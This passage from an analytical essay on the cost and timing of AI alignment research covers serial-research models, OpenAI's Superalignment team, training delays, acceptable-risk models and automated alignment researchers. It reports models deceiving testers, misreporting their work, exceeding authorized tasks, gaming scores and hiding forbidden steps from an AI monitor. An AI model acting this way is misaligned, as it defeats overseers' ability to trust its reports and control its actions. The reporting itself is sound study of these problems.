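Nobody has measured how long the serial part is. Treating its length the way Cotton-Barratt treats D shows what the uncertainty does to a budget. Suppose the longest chain of dependent steps is log-uniform between 2.5 and 25 years. With five years until the deadline, the chance that it fits is

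log(5/2.5) / log(25/2.5) ≈ 30%

With ten years, the chance of success is 60 percent, even with unlimited money. With the shorter deadline, it levels off at 30 percent however much is spent, and only more time can raise it. In Cotton-Barratt's model, by contrast, the chance keeps rising with spending until it reaches 100 percent.

### The price of haste

In the toy model, shortening the schedule doesn't change the total cost until it makes success impossible. Cook and Corlouer's research-stock equation implies a milder effect, where any shortening raises the total cost. The formulas below are not theirs but follow from their equation.

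Leave out decay for now, and set α to zero as they do. A funder who spends a constant amount x each year adds x^η to the stock each year, so after T years

R = T · x^η

Solving for the yearly spending gives x = (R/T)^(1/η). Multiplying by T gives the total:

C = R^(1/η) · T^(1−1/η)

If η is 1, the exponent of T is zero and the schedule doesn't affect the total. If η is 0.3, the exponent is about −2.33, so halving the time multiplies the total by 2^2.33, or about 5. Cook's range for η is 0.1 to 0.6, and halving the time multiplies the total by 512 if η is 0.1 and by about 1.6 if η is 0.6.

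With decay, waiting costs money too. Write δ for the size of λ. Constant spending now gives R = x^η · (1 − e^(−δT))/δ, and the total becomes

C = T · (δR / (1 − e^(−δT)))^(1/η)

To find the cheapest duration, take the logarithm of C and set its derivative with respect to T to zero:

1/T = (δ/η) / (e^(δT) − 1), or e^(δT) − 1 = δT/η

For η = 0.3, the solution is δT ≈ 2.06. The duration with the lowest total is therefore 2.06/0.03, or about 69 years, at Cook's guess for λ, and 2.06/0.2, or about 10 years, at the fast end of his range. The table gives the totals for a target of 100 units.

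| Years allowed | No decay | λ = −0.03 | λ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $109 billion | $139 billion | $501 billion |
| 10 | $22 billion | $35 billion | $353 billion |
| 25 | $2.5 billion | $8.2 billion | $555 billion |
| 50 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $1,090 billion |
| 100 | $0.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $2,170 billion |

The exact figure of 69 years matters little, since any duration from 50 to 100 years costs within 10 percent of the $4.2 billion minimum, but a five-year program costs 33 times the minimum.

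The cheapest duration exists only because the formula holds spending constant. A funder who could start small and raise spending by about 4 percent a year would pay $3.4 billion over the 69 years. More time would never raise this funder's total cost, because the funder could always spend nothing in the early years.

Cook and Corlouer also model serial research, but they mean something different by it than Soares does. They call research "highly serial" when α is −0.5, meaning that a few hard problems hold up the rest. This raises the total cost, but halving the time still multiplies that cost by about 5, and a planner with enough money can still meet any deadline. A planner who believes Soares should use Cook and Corlouer's equation only for the parallel part of the work.

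### Waiting for a mind to study

Many people who work on making AI more capable think that solving alignment in a late, concentrated effort would take less work overall. Soares sets out their case in an imagined dialogue with a conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher argues that alignment is hard today partly because nobody has an advanced artificial mind to examine. Once one exists, there may be few years left, but far more people will work on the problem, because the danger will be obvious, the best scientists will take an interest and companies will have strong financial reasons to solve it.

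The formula makes this look quite plausible. Suppose the same yearly spending produces m times as much research in the last years before AGI. Fitting the work into one-kth of the time then costs no more than spreading it out, as long as m is at least k^(1−η). For a funder who does everything in the last five years instead of over 25, m must be at least 5^0.7, or about 3.1. With decay at −0.03, the threshold is only 2.3, because late research has less time to go out of date. Dearnaley thinks most progress in alignment comes from the last five years or so, which suggests that work beside more capable systems could well be that much more productive.

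Cook and Corlouer also found that money spent late is useful. When they let the funder learn that AGI was exactly one year away and spend 20 percent of its money in that year, their measure of success rose by 56 percent. However, a reader found mistakes in the part of the model that produced this result.

Soares doubts that people would get even a few years, since several groups are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets leak, and people excited by a new system will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. But his main reply is that even with the extra researchers, serial time would still be lacking. Some people justify capabilities research by saying that it yields two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. In his view, they are using up serial time, which is scarce, to get more research that can be done in parallel, which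 is plentiful.

That follows if the serial part is nearly as long as the time available. If it takes five years instead of 25, and AGI moves from 26 years away to 24, the serial part still fits and the trade adds 900 person-years of useful work. The disagreement is mostly about the length of the longest serial chain, which hasn't been measured.

### More researchers or faster ones

AI systems that do research could shorten the chain, depending on how developers use them. Running a thousand copies of a model adds parallel labor, while a single copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in two and a half.

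The saving would be smaller if some of the 25 years were spent waiting for experiments or for people to check a result. Suppose thinking takes 20 of the years and waiting takes five. AI that thinks ten times as fast would then cut the chain to 2 + 5 = 7 years, and even faster thinking could not bring it below five. Soares's point about generations is harder to apply to AI. A new model can replace an old one in less time than a human career, but it is trained on the old generation's papers and may pick up the same bad concepts.

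People may also choose to stay involved in the research. In October 2025 OpenAI aimed to have fully autonomous AI research by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company now expects only that AI will do a significant fraction of its research by then, "in tandem" with its own researchers. If each step in a series waits for a person's judgment, the speed of the research depends on how quickly people make those judgments.

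The same AI also brings the deadline closer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, start from that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

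In Soares's model, whether alignment research meets the deadline depends on whether it speeds up as much as progress toward AGI. If AI doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 13 years instead of 26, and the four chunks of serial work take 12.5 years instead of 25, so the work still fits. If AGI arrives in 13 years but the serial work goes only one and a half times as fast, it takes almost 17 years and misses the deadline by nearly four, even though alignment research is moving faster than before.

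### Four years and a fifth of the compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced in July a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July. It planned to use alignment bootstrapping, running an automated researcher of roughly human ability on vast amounts of computing power. It would consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

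Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called it the largest investment in alignment ever made. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as adding that it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, after both leaders had resigned. Citing half a dozen sources, Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to its share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The *New Yorker* later found, according to Tech Brew, that the team got about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

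One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last year. The first reading gives four times as much as the second, so nobody could have stated the size of the budget without knowing which reading OpenAI meant.

About 25 people were still on the team at the end. Over four years, 25 people supply 100 person-years, equal to the serial part of Soares's model, but they would not have finished any of his four chunks. The plan could have worked only if the serial part was much shorter than he supposed, or if the automated researcher greatly shortened it.

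OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said its research teams would take up the work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, described an approach with much more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That is a move from serial to parallel work by Soares's rule of thumb. The original deadline is July 2027. OpenAI never provided the four years or the fifth of the compute, so the episode is almost no evidence of whether they would have been enough.

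### Six weeks, or two to three days

Developers can also move the deadline. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that he will extend it if progress on safety is not good enough by January.

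The AI Futures Project modeled how long this delays dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues during the six weeks.

Both figures can be right because they concern different deadlines. People preparing to align Anthropic's next model have six more weeks before its pretraining starts, while people preparing for the first dangerous AI have two or three more days.

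The delay also comes with extra labor. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people working for six weeks supply about 12 person-years, though much of that will go to security. In Soares's terms, Anthropic has added a fair amount of parallel labor but hardly any serial time.

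A "waiting period" would provide more time by temporarily barring a company from using a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
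| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, assuming developers keep to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's version exempts alignment and security work, so safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. This helps safety research speed up relative to capabilities research, which a delay without the exemption would not do.

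Even the longer period is much shorter than the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks it would take to make the risk very small, even with AI doing some of the safety research. One company cannot delay that long alone, since its competitors would reach the same capabilities first. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Lifland concludes that a long delay probably requires an international agreement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

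Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has gained any time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its investor filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

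### Paying for time

In the toy model with AGI 24 years away, success is impossible on any research budget, but one more year would make it possible. If somebody can delay AGI by a year, the cost of success becomes finite again, at 1,000 person-years of research plus the cost of the delay. Total research spending leaves out the cost of the delay.

Several groups bear the second part. In its filing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. People who would have benefited from AI sooner also lose out. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still argues for slowing down.

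Safety has running costs that are not research either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports one that lasts as long as a company keeps the monitoring in place.

Cook and Corlouer left bought time out of their model. They assumed that funders' spending does not affect when AGI arrives, and expected any real effect to be too small to matter much, at least if AGI was coming soon. Adding it to the haste formula shows how large the missing part could be. Suppose an AI system is ready now but has to wait until alignment research is finished, each year of waiting costs d, and research does not decay. The combined cost is

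R^(1/η) · T^(1−1/η) + d · T

A longer schedule lowers the cost of research but raises the cost of waiting. Setting the derivative of the combined cost to zero gives the cheapest schedule, where d · T = (1/η − 1) · C and C is the research cost. At η = 0.3, waiting costs 2.33 times as much as research on that schedule, so research is 30 percent of the combined cost, however expensive a year of waiting is.

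If the target is 100 units and waiting costs $10 billion a year, the cheapest schedule takes about eight years. The research costs $35 billion and the waiting $81 billion. If waiting costs $100 billion a year, the cheapest schedule takes about four years. Research spending rises fivefold to $175 billion, even though the research problem is the same, because each year saved is worth more.

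## Yudkowsky's added time and the acceptable risk

The schedules in the previous section all aim for the same 100 units of research, as if everyone agreed on how much risk is acceptable. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a claim about how much longer an AI project takes when it is done carefully, and this claim presupposes a certain level of acceptable risk.

Yudkowsky's claim appears in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and alignment. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, and produces an aligned advanced AI. He claims the careful project will normally take longer by at least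 50 percent or two years, whichever is less.

The two limits are equal when the reckless project takes four years. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three. If it takes ten, the careful one needs at least twelve, which is only 20 percent longer.

A project can count as careful here and still have an almost 75 percent chance of failing. The claim also covers projects with a 90 or 99.9 percent chance of success, since they clear the 25 percent threshold, but it gives only a minimum for their added time. At 99.9 percent, the added time could be 60 percent or 600 percent, and either would be consistent with the claim.

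The projects also build different systems. The aligned AI Yudkowsky has in mind carries out limited tasks and could be much less capable than the superintelligence it is compared with. Aligning an equally capable system would presumably take even longer.

### Why care takes time

Yudkowsky first argues from ordinary engineering. He thinks it normal for a project to take at least 50 percent longer if its product must work the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand, avoid even one catastrophic failure, or match complicated details of what its users want. An aligned AGI would have to do all three. A project's cost can grow by a much larger factor than its duration, since by his account NASA has produced nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line.

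One of Yudkowsky's examples includes a level of acceptable risk. He guesses that surgery on a person takes at least 50 percent longer than equally complex surgery on a large plant that the surgeons are allowed to kill 10 percent of the time.

His other argument is that nobody knows in advance which part will fail. If engineers had known that the Space Shuttle's O-rings were the weak point, they could have strengthened only those. Without that knowledge, they have to strengthen everything, much as Roman builders made some bridges so strong that they have stood for two thousand years. Better understanding would therefore reduce the effort needed to reach any given level of safety.

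For an AGI, Yudkowsky expects the extra work to include building a separate AI to inspect the first one and having people approve every major step. The builders would also have to stop and investigate when the system did something surprising, rather than patch it and carry on.

Yudkowsky writes that he has trouble imagining how anyone could object if they accept that an intelligent system could have almost any goal and that alignment is not trivial. But his 50 percent figures are impressions rather than measurements, and several of his examples are products whose failure can kill people. The comparison with a project that cuts every corner also favors his claim, because commercial developers need reliable products and so already do some of the careful project's work. Leaving out learning from human feedback, for example, might not have saved them any time overall.

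Some alignment training has also needed little data, as with the small set of advice data that worked so well for Kutasov and colleagues. Yudkowsky could reply that they were able to repeat their test as often as they liked, whereas his argument is about conditions that nobody can test in advance. His minimum added time seems plausible when compared with a truly reckless project, but less certain when compared with an ordinary commercial one.

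### The price of a lower risk

A simple calculation shows how the acceptable risk can affect the cost. It borrows the S-shaped success curve of Cook and Corlouer, in which the chance that AGI goes well depends on "preparedness", S, a combination of research and influence over developers:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

S0 is the preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely, and l controls how steeply the curve rises. If the acceptable risk is r, the chance of success must be 1 − r. Solving for S gives

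S = S0 + ln((1 − r)/r) / l

If preparedness consists entirely of research that does not go out of date, and the number of years is fixed, then under Cook's guess for diminishing returns, cost grows as the 3.33 power of preparedness. The table uses S0 = 10 and l = 1, which are only illustrative.

| Acceptable risk | Preparedness needed | Cost, compared with 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.9 | 0.35 |
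| 10% | 12.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 16.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 19.2 | 4.5 |

Reducing the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent roughly triples the cost. Reducing it to 0.1 percent from 75 percent, the highest risk that Yudkowsky's careful project may take, multiplies the cost by about 8.5. As in Forethought's model, no finite cost brings the risk to zero.

Making a catastrophe a hundred times less likely only triples the cost if the curve is steep. Cook and Corlouer use values of l between 0.05 and 0.20, which make the curve much flatter. With l at 0.1 and S0 still at 10, cutting the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent requires raising preparedness from 32 to 79, which multiplies the cost by about 20.

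The shape of the curve matters too, especially at very low risks. Suppose the odds of success grow as the tenth power of preparedness. This curve has the same height and slope as the first one at S0, and a 10 percent risk requires 12.5 units of preparedness, compared with 12.2 on the first curve. But a risk of one in a million requires 39.8 units rather than 23.8, which costs about 5.5 times as much. Experience with fairly common failures would hardly help anyone tell which curve is right.

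If l is extremely large, the curve becomes a vertical step at S0, and reaching any risk between zero and one takes almost the same preparedness. This is the threshold in Cotton-Barratt's model, which in effect assumes that people who have reduced the risk to 10 percent can reduce it to 0.1 percent with almost no additional preparedness.

Some standards may be impossible to meet with any amount of spending. Cook and Corlouer advise users to leave out the possibility that AGI will go badly whatever anybody does, since it does not change the best spending schedule, but it does limit which standards people can meet. If that possibility has a 5 percent probability, no amount of spending can bring the overall risk down to 1 percent.

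### Making a system safe and finding out whether it is

Suppose engineers know exactly how strong a bridge is, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flood will destroy it. Another bridge would survive any flood, but there is a 1 percent chance that it has a faulty weld and will collapse under the first train. The risk is the same, but inspecting the welds would help only with the second bridge.

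An AI system that people have judged to be aligned may likewise still pose some risk because it fails in rare circumstances. People may also be unsure whether they have solved the problem. More alignment research can reduce the remaining risk, and better tests can show whether the judgment was right.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the two separately. In his model, the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. The system's chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Passing one test at the start would lower the average to about 20 percent, and failing it would raise the average to about 80 percent, without any change to the system itself.

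Bostrom notes that such tests usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Starting from even odds, it would take 26 passes in a row to make the lower figure twenty times as likely as the higher one.

Stricter safety standards require far more testing. A system with a 10 percent chance of failing each test has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 29 in a row. Ruling out a 1 percent risk with the same confidence takes 299 passes in a row, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Testing grows tenfold each time the acceptable risk falls tenfold, while the preparedness in the table above grows by only about 2.3 units. Proving that a system is safe enough could therefore take more work than making it safe enough. Even 3,000 passes would be weak evidence of safety if the model recognized the tests and behaved better because of them.

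More information can raise the risk at launch as well as lower it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The decision-maker is better off in both because they can launch early if the results are good and delay if they are bad.

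### The risk Bostrom's model accepts

Bostrom mainly asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

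When waiting is possible, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people also die each year. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p0 the risk today, and k the rate at which research reduces it. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/k) · ln(p0(m0 + k) / (m0 − m1))

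The risk after waiting that long is p0 · e^(−kt). Substituting his formula for t gives

risk at launch = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

The starting risk determines how long people wait but not the risk they finally accept. If it is already below that level, they launch at once. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50 percent. Bostrom's fuller version discounts the future by 3 percent a year, treats life after launch as twice as good, and gives less weight to extra years in an already long life.

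| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, simple version | Risk at launch | Best wait, fuller version | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

In this model, the risk worth accepting depends on how quickly research can reduce it. A planner needs to know the acceptable risk to name a single cost for alignment, but can't choose it beforehand.

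The acceptable risk also depends on whose interests count. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the simple formula gives 48 percent for people with ten years left to live and 13 percent for people with 60. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

He thinks safety research will progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He does not think this supports any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could drive development into secret programs or less cooperative countries.

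Most of the criticism concerns counting only people alive today. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that this assumption largely determines the answer, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, which can be useful even to people who give that view only some weight. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count.

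The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the model reflects what living people want either. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also complains that Bostrom never discusses consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence.

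Counting future people would lower the acceptable risk in the model. Even a correct calculation, though, would not give a company the right to impose the result on everyone else without their consent. If the standard requires worldwide agreement, nobody can know the cost of meeting it until people have agreed.

### What people would pay and what safety costs

Bostrom measures what is sacrificed for safety in lives lost while waiting. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, measures it in money. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

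In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation, the same size as today's population, raises the best spending to 29.5 percent. In either case, no amount of spending would lower the risk to a standard of 0.1 percent.

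Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main unknowns. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In a Stanford business school article (Gilson 2026), Jones says he can't give the exact figure but that it is far above current spending. One percent of US GDP would be over $310 billion a year.

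None of these figures is an estimate of what alignment costs. You might be willing to pay $100,000 for a medicine that the pharmacy sells for $10. Willingness to pay depends on how bad the risk is, while cost depends on how hard the risk is to remove. The best budget depends on both, and in Jones's model it doesn't simply rise as the problem gets harder:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk |
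|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |

People value their lives equally in all three rows. It makes sense to spend less and live with more risk when money achieves little, and a smaller budget is enough when it achieves a lot. Jones assumed the percentages in the first column rather than deriving them from evidence about alignment research.

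One year of spending at $310 billion would exceed Dearnaley's figure of roughly $200 billion for the whole Apollo program. Jones's argument therefore supports paying for an Apollo-sized alignment program if that program would remove much of the risk, but it can't show that alignment needs a program of that size.

### The model that missed the bar

In practice, AI companies mostly set their own standards. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October.

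*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond authorized tasks without first checking with users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse in these respects and keep refining the underlying model.

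OpenAI could have released the same model in October without more alignment work if its standard had been slightly lower. Instead, it had to pay for the investigation and further training, and give up whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. The model's capabilities and the way OpenAI had trained it were the same under both standards.

The bar also depends on how people will use the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model could therefore be aligned well enough for researchers inside the company to use and still need months of work before its public release.

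This kind of bar is hard to compare with the risk levels in Yudkowsky's, Bostrom's or Jones's work. It concerns how well a model stays within its instructions and reports what it has done. The company did not express it as a probability of catastrophe, so nobody could use it to look up a cost in the table of preparedness.

Besides costing more, a stricter alignment standard might produce a model that gives up more easily, and a total of alignment spending would not include that loss. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

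## Anthropic's automated researchers and the price of research

Most estimates so far assume that people do the research. Two experiments in 2026 show what it can cost when AI does it. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. In August, a second group gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehavior to fix.

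### Ninety-seven percent for $18,000

The April problem was "weak-to-strong supervision". If people one day train systems more capable than themselves, their feedback will contain mistakes that the systems could have avoided. Wen and colleagues imitated this with two small language models, one about eight times the size of the other. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They trained the larger model only on the smaller one's judgments, many of which were wrong, and aimed to make it more accurate than the smaller one.

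They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting direction and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap.

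The score of 0.97 comes from one dataset and one pair of small models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math and made results worse on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so it probably wasn't the method that scored 0.97. They suspect their set-up was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. Either way, the $18,000 bought a method that works on small models, and a method that works on Claude would have cost more.

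The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math data, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents deduced the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

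### Ten failures at $4 an hour

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents work on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and check its score.

The score combines three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another therefore scores 40 percent, and a method that fails to improve on any one of the tests scores zero.

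| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
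| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

All ten methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But instruction-following scores fell with all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These drops were within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but cannot show that they are unchanged.

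An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. The $4 excludes the GPU (a specialized chip) that each agent used to train its models, whereas the April figure of $22 included computing.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For four of them, at least one human idea had improved the model and passed the check on general ability. The researchers spent up to 160 hours, or $24,000, on their 20 ideas for those four. The teams of agents needed 172 agent-hours, or about $690 in model use, to beat the best of those ideas.

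The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' winning result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Stronger researchers with more time might also have done better. These caveats do not as easily explain why the agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

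Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

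That result on a production model is much better than April's, perhaps because the agent worked on the production model from the start. The two percentages are not quite comparable, though. Sonnet 5 picked its winner using the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65 percent, and the audit covers only these ten failures. No one checked whether the improvement persists after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

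A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Other agents had built training data to imitate the tests, or disguised a forbidden step so that the AI reviewing their plans would miss it. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

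They also doubt that the low price will last for harder problems. Some failures have no test yet because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anybody to write one. Others may appear only when a model works by itself for several days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each result takes half an hour, but not when each takes days.

### One task in four units

The April task shows how much the choice of unit matters. Assume an eight-hour day, 250 working days in a person-year, and the August rate of $150 an hour for the two researchers. Also assume that two people each spend a day checking the agents' best method, and that every researcher and agent keeps one GPU busy while working.

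| | Two researchers | Nine agents and two people checking |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| Dollars | $16,800 | $20,400 |
| Compute | 112 GPU-hours | 800 GPU-hours |
| Calendar time | 7 days | 6 days |
| Performance gap recovered | 23% | 97% |

Switching to agents cuts the person-years by 86 percent and saves a day. It also uses seven times as much compute and raises the cost by about a fifth, although counting the researchers' own GPUs would narrow that difference by a few hundred dollars. Someone who forecast the task's requirements in person-years would therefore conclude that AI had greatly reduced them, even though the task had become slightly more expensive in dollars.

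The agents also got a better result. They cost $210 per percentage point recovered, compared with $730 for the researchers. But nobody knows what it would have cost the two researchers to reach 97 percent, or whether they would ever have reached it.

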